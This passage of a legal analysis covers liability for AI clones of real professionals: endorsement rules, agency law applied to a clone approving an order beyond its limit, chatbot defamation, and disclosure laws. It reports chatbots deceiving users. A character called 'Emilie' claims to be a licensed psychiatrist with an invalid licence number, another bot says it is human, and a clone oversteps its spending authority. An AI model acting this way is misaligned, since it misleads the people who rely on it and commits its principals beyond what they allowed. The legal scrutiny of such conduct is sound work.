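Endorsement law covers only a small part of what advisers' clones say. When the management coach's clone tells someone to speak to their boss today, it isn't promoting a product, so the Guides don't apply, however bad the advice is. Nor would they apply if the dermatologist's clone told a user to take shorter showers.

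Praise for a product isn't always an endorsement. In one FTC example, a dog owner buys a new brand of dog food and praises it online. The post isn't an endorsement because the owner has no connection to the manufacturer, but it becomes one if the manufacturer later features it on its home page. A clone that recommends a cream from a company with no link to the app is in much the same position as the dog owner. The Guides would probably not cover the recommendation, even if the dermatologist would reject it.

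However, the app is also a product. If it uses the dermatologist's name to sell subscriptions, customers may reasonably think she recommends the service. That implied recommendation must reflect her honest opinion of the clone, even if the clone never mentions a cream. Grammarly's Expert Review raised a similar problem, because customers could take the experts' names as approval of the tool.

A harder problem is that the Guides assume the endorser held an opinion before the advertiser used it. An advertiser can ask a racing driver about tyres before writing the script, but a clone may produce an opinion on a cream that the dermatologist has never heard of. The app could let the clone recommend only products from a list of those she has evaluated, with a review date for each. For any other product, the clone would have to say she hasn't evaluated it. Users would lose some of the convenience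 of a clone that can answer anything, but only for paid recommendations.

### AI endorsers and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Advertisers have a commercial reason to put a human face on AI recommendations. In a 2026 Vogue Business survey described in *Spot the Difference* (Ayala, 2026), 27 per cent of consumers trusted influencers' recommendations more than AI chatbots', while 8 per cent trusted chatbots' more.

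In July 2026 the *New York Times* reported finding hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. Many had fabricated credentials, and some falsely claimed supplements worked better than prescription drugs. According to EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*, one buyer was an older woman with an autoimmune condition.

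Most of these doctors seem to have been invented. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) uses "AI influencer" for a persona with no person behind it, unlike a clone. An official at the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, said that an avatar "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits" (MediaPost, *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice*, 2026). That is also true of a clone, but the person it imitates may have used the product, and the advertiser can ask them. An invented doctor has no experience with the product and no medical expertise.

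The FTC's recent cases have mostly involved simpler fakery. In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of publishing thousands of five-star reviews written by its own employees. The company also allegedly used bots to post comments from fake profiles that appeared to belong to real people. The FTC charged it under the FTC Act and the fake reviews rule, and later finalised a settlement.

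The FTC has become less willing to pursue companies that only supply AI tools. On 22 December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the fake reviews rule. It also set aside an earlier settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate reviews (DLA Piper, 2025). Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, had objected to the original case. *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (Fox Rothschild, 2026) quotes his argument that the same theory would let the agency ban Adobe Photoshop because someone had used it to make a false celebrity endorsement.

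Ferguson's argument would help the developer of a general model much more than the skin-care app. The app chooses which celebrity appears to endorse which product and earns a commission when the product sells, while Photoshop's maker does neither. But none of these actions involved an authorised clone of a real adviser, so any account of how the FTC would treat one is still a prediction. In September 2026, the agency also asked whether to update its separate rule on impersonating governments and businesses.

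### The same cream in Britain

British rules on medical endorsements can be stricter. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 ban advertisements to the public that refer to health professionals' recommendations of a medicine. If the eczema cream were a medicine, such as one containing hydrocortisone, the maker couldn't advertise it through the dermatologist's clone, even though she had tested the cream, still recommended it and wanted the app to disclose the commission.

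An ordinary moisturiser would fall under the advertising industry's code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence that a testimonial is genuine, along with contact details for the person who gave it. A transcript would prove only what the clone said, so the advertiser would need evidence from the dermatologist herself before the clone recommended the moisturiser to anyone.

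## Apparent authority and who is bound by the AI's words

A clone can approve an order, agree to a price or accept a deadline, and someone may spend money because of what it said. Whether such a promise binds anyone is mainly a question of agency law, the rules about people who act for others.

In 2006 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of these rules in the United States. Courts often follow it, although it isn't a statute. In agency law, the principal is the person the agent acts for. Goffman uses "principal" slightly differently, for the person whose position the words establish.

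### How one person can bind another

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency begins when two people agree that one will act for the other, under the other's control. The agent then has actual authority to do whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done.

Instructions always leave gaps. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have charged $75. The boss probably has to accept the expense, because the choice was reasonable given the urgency and the lack of detail.

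Under section 2.03, a person has apparent authority to bind a principal if an outsider, called the third party, reasonably believes that the person has authority. That belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's own words or conduct.

H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a chapter in an open law casebook, illustrates both requirements. Richard owns a gas station and has told his employee Paul not to sell car-care products, but he tells a customer, "Paul can help you with anything you need." If Paul then sells her two air fresheners, Richard is probably bound, because his remark led her to think Paul could sell them. Richard probably isn't bound if Paul sells her the whole station, because it isn't reasonable to think that an attendant can sell the land. If Jake, who doesn't work there, buys the uniform online and sells air fresheners in the shop, his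 customer reasonably believes he is allowed to sell them, but Richard isn't bound because he did nothing to cause that belief.

An agent therefore can't create apparent authority just by claiming it. If a clone writes "I am authorised to approve this", the principal must still have given the third party some reason to believe it.

Under the estoppel rule in section 2.05, someone who never suggested that another person had authority may still be liable to a third party who justifiably relied on the belief that a deal was on their account. The rule applies if they caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or if they knew of it, knew it might lead others to act, and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it.

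A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, this binds the principal as if the agent had acted with actual authority. DeMott was the Restatement's Reporter, in charge of drafting it.

Finally, a principal may have to pay for an agent's torts, which are civil wrongs such as fraud and defamation. Section 7.08 covers torts that an agent commits by using apparent authority. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of a shop owner who tells customers that an assistant will help them buy a bike. The assistant then lies that the bike is made of vibranium, a fictional metal. The owner is liable for the fraud because the owner's introduction gave the assistant the apparent authority to commit it.

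### Software as an instrument

A clone does not fit these rules directly, because an agent has to be a person. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook that a machine or program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". The Restatement's commentary, which Wu (2026) quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

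An instrument can commit its user to a deal even though it isn't an agent. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) retells the Restatement's example of a dog that fetches beer from a shopkeeper, who bills the owner. When the dog starts fetching beer the owner didn't ask for, the owner still has to pay, having taught the shopkeeper to treat the dog's visits as orders.

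A federal appeals court took a similar view of AI in August 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users, under the main federal anti-hacking law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court describing the assistant as "a tool, not a person". On that view, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The court decided only that question and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

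The ruling fits a delegate better than a public clone. Wu notes that the assistant ran in a browser on the user's own computer, whereas many newer systems run on the provider's servers. A coach's clone also runs on a deployer's servers, and the coach may have no part in a given conversation. Wu suggests asking on whose behalf the software was acting, which would make the provider answerable once it used the session for its own purposes.

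### Whether the comparison with human agents helps

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to AI, without arguing that software is legally an agent. One example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000, which doesn't specify what the AI may sell, to whom or how. Human agents also receive incomplete instructions, and the law expects them to interpret these reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often, but doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

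Desai and Riedl also use agency law only by analogy, and warn that treating software as a legal person could let companies escape liability. They criticise Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and neglecting third parties, who need to know whom they are dealing with and who will pay. The criticism is a little harsh, since Kolt does discuss effects on wider society, but third parties such as a supplier with an unpaid invoice have a narrower problem.

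Desai and Riedl's remedy relies on engineering. Programs deal with each other through fixed interfaces, and an interface can reject any order above a set amount, which is a more reliable control than threatening an employee with a lawsuit. They also think that software could be required to disclose to third parties who the principal is and how far the software's authority extends. This approach works well for purchases that pass through an ordering system but less well in conversation, because a clone that can't issue a purchase order can still write "approved" in an email.

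Other scholars think the analogy is misleading. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the analogy encourages users to expect loyalty that no AI system can give, because the companies that train, host and adapt a model all influence what it does. On this view, only the company that provides the service can be the legal agent. The paper also argues that there is no agency relationship when an AI tool updates a user's blog, because the tool "ghosts" under the user's name. Much the same reasoning applies to a delegate that writes as its user.

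The legal scholar Shawn Bayern objects that agency law "needlessly complicates" how the law deals with unexpected actions by algorithms (quoted in an earlier version of Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, agrees that existing agency law can't deal adequately with the hidden parties behind an AI agent, but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

Whether a court treats the clone as an agent or as an instrument matters most for the duties an AI provider owes its own users. For a third party, the two approaches often give the same result. The court asks what the principal led the third party to believe if the clone is an agent, and how a reasonable person would have understood the message if it is an instrument.

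### A $40,000 order

Suppose an executive at a furniture company has an authorised clone that answers suppliers by email. The company lets the executive approve orders of up to $100,000 but limits the clone to $10,000. A supplier asks about $40,000 worth of custom hinges, and the clone replies, "Approved, please go ahead."

The supplier spends $22,000 on the hinges before the executive cancels. Finishing them would have cost another $10,000, and the supplier can sell the unfinished hinges for $7,000. If the company is bound by the contract, it owes the supplier the $40,000 price minus the $10,000 saved and the $7,000 resale value, or $23,000. That includes the $8,000 profit the supplier expected. If a court compensates the supplier only for what it lost by relying on the message, the award is $22,000 − $7,000, or $15,000.

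| What happened | Is the company bound? | Likely award |
|---|---|---|
| The executive had told the supplier, "My clone handles my orders" | Probably, by apparent authority or its equivalent for software | $23,000 |
| The executive had told the supplier about the $10,000 limit | No | Nothing |
| The supplier knew it was a clone, which the company had offered only for product questions | Probably not | Nothing |
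| The supplier thought the executive was writing | Probably, because the message counts as the executive's | $23,000 |
| The clone was only for product questions, but the executive saw the message and kept quiet | Possibly, by estoppel | Up to $15,000, perhaps more |
| The executive read the message and told the supplier to carry on | Yes, by ratification or a new agreement | $23,000 |

Apparent authority depends on the company's conduct, because the company would have to pay. It gave the executive a job that includes dealing with suppliers, so what the executive tells them about the clone is traceable to the company.

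The $10,000 limit protects the company only if the supplier knows about it or has good reason to suspect it. If the clone had approved three $30,000 orders and the company had paid for all of them, the supplier would have good reason to trust a fourth approval. This would be true even if the company had cut the limit to $10,000 the week before and told nobody, because under section 3.11 apparent authority can outlast actual authority. A supplier whose previous orders had all been for about $500 should probably have checked before accepting a much larger one.

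The supplier's reliance can still be reasonable if it knows it is dealing with a clone, since the executive may have vouched for the clone. But that knowledge makes some behaviour harder to defend. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a social media post from February 2026 about a small British business whose chatbot offered a customer 80 per cent off. The customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading it to raise the discount, then placed an order worth more than £8,000, which the business cancelled. A supplier who argued with the clone until it approved the hinges would have a similarly weak claim to have believed the approval.

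If the supplier had already spent $9,000 when the executive read the message and kept quiet, the silence can have caused at most the remaining $13,000 of spending. An executive who never reads the clone's messages has no knowledge to act on, though the supplier could argue that it was careless to let a clone email suppliers unchecked.

Ratification also generally requires knowledge. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case about unlawful text-message advertising. The company had not ratified its agent's messages, because it didn't know about the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A $40,000 invoice on the executive's desk would lead a reasonable person to investigate.

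### When the listener sees no agent

Apparent authority is hard to apply when the supplier thinks the executive is writing. Section 2.03 requires a belief that someone has authority to act for the principal, but this supplier doesn't believe anyone is acting for the executive. The Restatement has detailed rules for an undisclosed principal, where the third party sees only the agent. A clone that passes as the executive is the opposite case, because the third party sees only the principal.

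Ratification has the same difficulty, since it applies when someone acted as an agent or claimed to, and the clone claimed to be the executive. American law on cheques lets people ratify forged signatures, so a court might not insist on the agency requirement. The executive could also avoid the difficulty by telling the supplier to go ahead, which would be a new agreement.

Attributing the message to the executive is more natural. If someone sets up a system to send messages under their own name, a reasonable recipient will treat those messages as that person's, just as a customer may rely on an automatically generated invoice. Estoppel can help where attribution is doubtful. As worded, it requires only a belief that the deal is on the person's account, so it can protect a supplier who doesn't know that a clone exists.

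The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Despite the name, the official comments describe it as a tool. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other or with a person, even if nobody on the side using the program knew about the deal. The furniture company therefore can't escape the order just because no human read the clone's reply.

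But the company can still dispute whose act the reply was. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, including an act done through an electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise accepts contracts that electronic agents make, as long as the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither law settles what happens when a program goes beyond what its user allowed. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* treats this as a question of when the earlier delegation and the program's later conduct together amount to the user's assent.

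The contract may also lack a valid signature. Contracts for goods worth $500 or more usually need a signed record, and an electronic signature requires a person's intent to sign, which is doubtful if the executive never saw the email. The supplier could rely on an exception for custom-made goods that a seller has already begun to make and can't readily sell to other customers.

The same questions arise when ChatGPT sends messages from its user's account without the user reading them. *Delegating to Machines*, a legal presentation, suggests that a merchant can reasonably assume an AI has authority if its order comes through the user's authenticated account. That is sensible when the user connected the AI to the account, but it goes too far as a general rule, because a thief with a stolen password also uses an authenticated account. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* treats it as a hard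 question whether a consumer creates apparent authority by setting up an AI agent.

### Imitations that the named person never authorised

Suppose a stranger builds a clone of the executive from public interviews and uses it to order the hinges. The supplier may have excellent reasons to believe the message, but neither the executive nor the company did anything to cause that belief. The executive and the company are in the same position as Richard when Jake turns up in a uniform he bought online, so the order doesn't bind them, however convincing the imitation is.

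Once the executive learns about the imitation, keeping quiet could lead to liability by estoppel. If the executive knows which supplier has received the order, a quick email would be enough. A celebrity can't contact everyone who has talked to a fake clone, so a public warning and a complaint to the platform should usually be a reasonable response. Knowing that fakes exist is also different from knowing that a particular supplier is about to spend $22,000.

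The supplier can sue the stranger for fraud if the imitation was deliberate. A company that deploys an unauthorised imitation without meaning to deceive may still be liable for negligent misrepresentation, or giving false information without reasonable care. A customer who lost money by following a comment under Julia Angwin's name in Grammarly would have no claim against Angwin, because she had not agreed to the use of her name. Any claim would be against Superhuman, Grammarly's owner.

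### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later decisions

The best-known decision about a chatbot's promise concerned negligent misrepresentation. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

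In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

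The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had apparent authority or had made a contract. Hinojosa argues that courts should use apparent authority in such cases, because a company that puts a branded chatbot in an official customer-service role leads people to trust it. This traces the belief to the company, as the doctrine requires, though courts would still have to extend a rule about people to software. The choice between apparent authority and negligent misrepresentation also affects how much a claimant recovers. Damages for negligent misrepresentation usually cover what someone lost by relying on a statement, so in the hinge example the supplier would probably get $15,000 instead of $23,000.

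A German appeals court reached a similar result under consumer-protection law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbot on a cosmetic-treatment company's website falsely described two celebrity doctors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as medical specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, ordered an end to the false descriptions and held the doctors responsible. But the doctors were the company's managing directors, so the decision gives little guidance on a doctor who only licenses a clone to someone else's company. The court allowed its decision to be appealed.

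DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, even if they took reasonable care. Two decisions are weak evidence for that, especially since Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless. DLA Piper had found no similar US decision by June 2026. One reason may be that businesses often prefer to honour a mistake. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who accepted the wrong prices his AI had quoted to customers.

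California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether others share the blame. A coach might argue, for instance, that the deployer changed the clone's instructions without permission.

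### When a clone defames someone else

A clone can also harm people outside the conversation. Suppose a listener asks the management coach's authorised clone about a rival coach, and it replies, "I wouldn't hire her. She was convicted of fraud." The rival has no convictions, and she loses a client because of the false claim.

The deployer is the most obvious defendant. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements", so it did not need to decide whether the AI was anyone's agent. A US court might not follow a German one, but the same reasoning would apply to a deployer that built the coach's clone and offered it to the public.

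The coach's liability is less certain. According to Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Defamation Through An Agent*, a person who instructs an agent to make a defamatory statement can be sued along with the agent. This coach gave no such instruction, so the rival could instead rely on section 7.08, which can cover defamation an agent commits with apparent authority. If the coach advertised the clone with the words "Ask it anything you would ask me", listeners had reason to take its opinion of the rival as the coach's. A court would still have to apply the section to a clone by analogy.

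Fault is a further obstacle. When a human agent defames someone, a court can hold the principal responsible for the agent's carelessness or malice. A clone has no obvious state of mind to attribute to the coach, and Kolt notes that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". *The Phantom Agent* argues that this needn't stop a court, because the law already infers and imputes intent where no individual's state of mind settles the matter. No US court has applied that argument to a clone's defamatory statement, so the rival would do better to show that a person was careless, for example by launching the clone without testing what it said about competitors. Carelessness can be difficult to prove. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because he had not shown that the company was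 negligent.

If the coach were an employer and the clone an employee, the coach might escape liability by showing that the remark was unrelated to the job. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *No Vicarious Liability Unless Statement Made Within Scope of Employment* explains that employers aren't liable for everything their employees say about other people. This defense is harder to apply to a clone, because it has no off-duty conversations and a listener who asks it whom to hire is using it for roughly its intended purpose.

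The coach can protect against such claims with a licence that requires the deployer to pay any damages and legal costs. The rival could still sue the coach, and the deployer's promise would be worth little if the deployer went bankrupt, as Lovo did.

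## Laws on AI disclosure and impersonation, and the disclaimer defence

An indemnity only settles which party pays. Laws that protect the public apply regardless of what the coach and the deployer have agreed. Most of these laws make no distinction between a chatbot that speaks as a real coach and one that speaks as an invented coach.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, creates a broad duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later but left Article 50 almost unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The only Article 50 duty it delayed is the marking of output in a form that software can detect, which companies with generative systems already on the market must do by 2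 December 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the duties for chatbots and deepfakes were not delayed.

The Act calls a company a "provider" if it puts an AI system on the market under its own name. A provider must design the system so that people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. A company that sells a coach's clone under its own brand will usually be a provider, even if it rents the underlying model. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

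The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can do so authoritatively. A provider may leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice at the start usually suffices, but the Commission expects reminders from AI companions and from systems that give health or financial advice. The system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. The Oscar Wilde bot that told Phillips it was "quite human" would break this rule if it gave the same answer to someone in the EU.

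For delegates, the duty to disclose depends on who sends the message. The Commission excludes AI text that a human has properly reviewed and sent, so a friend who receives a text that ChatGPT drafted and the user approved has no right to a notice. If the user lets ChatGPT send texts automatically, the AI is probably interacting with the friend directly, and the friend should be told. The Act exempts people using AI in their private lives from its duties on deployers, but OpenAI could not rely on that exemption because this duty falls on the provider.

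The Commission's examples of deepfakes include the cloned voice of a podcast presenter and a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees. Neither example depends on whether the person agreed, so authorised clones need the label too. But the Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video. Its separate duty to label AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which excludes private correspondence. A text-only clone of Kim Scott used in private chats would therefore need only the general chatbot notice.

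### Chatbot and advertising laws in US states

The United States has no general federal equivalent, and state laws differ over who must disclose and when.

| Law | Who must disclose | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots (2019) | Anyone who uses an online bot to deceive people into buying something or to influence a vote | Before the deception can work | Up to $2,500 per violation under general consumer law |
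| Utah, generative AI (2024, amended 2025) | Businesses dealing with consumers; licensed professionals | When a consumer clearly asks; for professionals, at the start of high-risk interactions | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine, chatbots (2025) | Businesses that use chatbots in trade | When a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human | Remedies under the state's unfair-practices law |
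| New York, AI companions (2025) | Companies that operate them | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, companion chatbots (2026) | Companies that operate them | When a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, synthetic performers (2026) | Advertisers who know their advertisement contains one | In the advertisement | $1,000, then $5,000 for later violations |

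Utah's general duty applies only if the listener asks, so it does little for people like Zhu and Molnar's readers, who rarely suspected AI. New York's companion law applies whether or not the user asks, but it covers only systems that keep up something like a personal relationship. A coach's clone that remembers a user's troubles and asks how they are feeling might qualify, while one that answers isolated questions about meetings probably would not. Pennsylvania may follow New York, as Governor Josh Shapiro's administration has proposed requiring companies to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human.

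In some states, disclosure isn't enough. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A therapist who licensed an AI clone to treat patients there could face a ban even if every session began with a notice that the clone was an AI.

New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose their use but mostly leaves out imitations of real people. It defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that looks like a human performer but isn't recognisable as any identifiable one. An advertiser that invents a doctor to sell eczema cream must therefore disclose this, but the law doesn't require disclosure of a recognisable clone of a well-known actor. It also exempts audio advertisements, so a cloned voice on the radio needs no label either.

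This is probably because New York already protects real people by requiring their consent. But the label is meant to inform the audience, which consent doesn't do. Once an actor has consented, this law gives viewers no right to know that the actor never made the recording.

More states also now impose civil or criminal liability for AI content that copies someone's identity, according to *Is This Real?*, a 2026 overview from the law firm Wiley. The overview describes a separate, fast-growing group of laws on impersonating political candidates.

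### The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule

In February 2024 the FTC finalised a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. It prohibits anyone in commerce from falsely posing as a business or government body, or as someone who works for one, and from falsely claiming to be endorsed by one. A 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it much harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. The rule lets the agency go straight to federal court to recover that money and seek civil penalties.

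The rule already covers some imitations of individuals. The stranger who cloned a furniture executive to order hinges would break it by posing as an officer of the company. Someone who imitated an independent writer, or a private person with no business, probably would not break it.

On the same day, the FTC proposed two additions that would have extended the rule to the impersonation of individuals and to businesses that supply the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation, meaning the tools or services that make it possible. The agency asked whether it should be unlawful for a company, such as an AI platform that creates images, video or text, to provide a service that it knows or has reason to know is being used to harm consumers through impersonation.

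Neither proposal appears to have become law. When the FTC asked in September 2026 whether to update the rule, it still described the rule as one about impersonating governments and businesses. It is less clear whether the agency has formally abandoned the proposals or left them pending. Its decision to set aside the Rytr settlement suggests little enthusiasm for holding suppliers liable, at least under its present leadership.

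Ferguson's comparison with Photoshop is weaker against a rule based on knowledge. Adobe rarely learns what customers make with its software, whereas a chatbot platform runs the imitation on its own servers and receives the complaints about it. Still, "reason to know" is vague, and a company that fears liability might read far more of its users' private conversations.

### Disclosing the machine but not the person's approval

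Suppose a company sells an unauthorised clone of the management coach that opens every conversation with "You are talking to an AI" and repeats this every three hours. The clone could satisfy every chatbot law in the table while customers assumed that the coach had built it. An authorised clone could comply in the same way without ever mentioning that the coach hasn't seen its advice. Both clones would have given AI disclosure but not attribution disclosure.

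The Commission comes closest to asking for more than disclosure that the speaker is an AI. It thinks AI agents should also disclose whom they act for, so that people know who has delegated authority and who is accountable. That would help a supplier who receives an order from an executive's clone, or someone listening to a coach's clone that acts for an app company. But an agent could name the person it acts for without revealing whether that person had approved a particular message. Article 50 itself mentions only the machine, so a court might not require agents to name anyone.

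General consumer law covers part of the gap. A company that falsely advertises a clone as approved by the coach can break the EU's rules on misleading commercial practices, or section 5 of the FTC Act. These laws are harder to apply when the company puts the coach's name above the chat and says nothing about permission, because whoever brings the case has to show what customers understood by the name. The FTC's proposal on individuals would have made such cases easier, since it also covered false claims of a person's endorsement or affiliation.

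Legislators have a practical reason to require AI notices first, because they are easier to check. An inspector can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as AI. To check an attribution notice, the inspector would need the licence and perhaps a record of which answers the coach had reviewed. People also read each notice less carefully when there are more of them, a problem the Commission calls "banner blindness". These are reasons to keep an attribution notice short, but an AI notice can't replace it.

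### Pennsylvania's case against "Emilie"

Companies often treat a notice as a defence as well as a duty, arguing that they shouldn't have to answer for what a bot said if the listener was told not to believe it. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, filed on 1 May 2026, tests that argument.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a user-made character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told her that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked if she could assess whether medication might help, she replied that it was "within my remit as a Doctor".

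Emilie then said she had studied medicine at Imperial College London and had practised for seven years. When the investigator asked if she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave an invalid licence number. The platform had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with her by mid-April.

Pennsylvania accuses Character.AI of practising medicine without a licence and wants an injunction. *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company declined to comment on the suit but said that it posts disclaimers. These tell users that characters are not real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice. The law firm Dechert sets out the legal argument behind this reply, which is that a user who knows a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

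The disclaimer defence might work against an injured user who wanted damages. It fits the state's case poorly, because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was harmed. The legislature evidently wanted to stop unlicensed people from treating patients before something went wrong, so it doesn't matter whether a patient believed them.

Character.AI has a better argument that Emilie wasn't practising medicine. An actor who plays a psychiatrist and recites a licence number on television isn't treating anyone, and Emilie's description invited the user to play a part. But unlike the actor, Emilie asked about the investigator's own symptoms and offered to assess him. Someone who really was depressed could have had the same conversation and received the same offer.

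The character also contradicted the disclaimer. The company wrote a general notice that its characters were fictional, but its model told one user, in answer to a direct question, that the character was licensed in his state. The FTC has long advised advertisers that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one. Other plaintiffs have made similar complaints about Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky accuses the company of failing to disclose that its bots could assure children they were real. Megan Garcia's suit alleged that the company had programmed its bots to present themselves as a real person and a licensed psychotherapist, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025).

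The state's evidence also has limits. The complaint relies mainly on one conversation, in which an investigator asked the questions most likely to produce a false claim. The 45,500 interactions don't show how many people believed Emilie was a doctor. But other chatbots behaved the same way. Reporters at Spotlight PA, a news organisation, tried doctor characters on other companion and role-playing sites, sometimes writing the character's description themselves. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that bots on five sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

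The court may never decide the point, because Character.AI is in bankruptcy. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell or license substantially all its assets, free of existing claims as far as the law allows. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. Bankruptcy usually doesn't stop a state from enforcing its public-safety laws, but an injunction against Character.AI would achieve little if another company took over the characters.

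According to Dechert, a New York bill would not let operators of the chatbots it covers "waive or disclaim liability" by telling people that they are talking to a machine. Violations would carry penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users could not sue. The state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly.

### When the persona is a real person

Suppose a user had given Emilie the name and photograph of a real psychiatrist in Philadelphia, without the psychiatrist's permission. The bot might then give the psychiatrist's actual licence number, taken from the state's public register. A patient who looked up the invented Emilie's number could have exposed her, but the same check would now seem to confirm that the bot was genuine.

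The usual disclaimer, "Characters are not real people", also becomes inaccurate. It is true of Emilie, but the psychiatrist exists and has a practice. A listener could reasonably take the notice to mean that the chatbot is an AI version of her, which leaves open whether she supplied its advice. To remove that impression, the company would need an attribution disclosure saying that she has not agreed to the chatbot and has no part in it. A company that could truthfully write this should consider why it is hosting the character.

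Even a perfect disclaimer would only keep the listener from being deceived. The psychiatrist, like Sewell Setzer's family, may object to the imitation existing at all, and publicity statutes may help her if the use is commercial. The fiction defence is stronger for a satirical bot of a president than for a bot that seriously discusses a user's depression under a local doctor's name, because the satirical bot's exaggeration makes it clear that it is an imitation.

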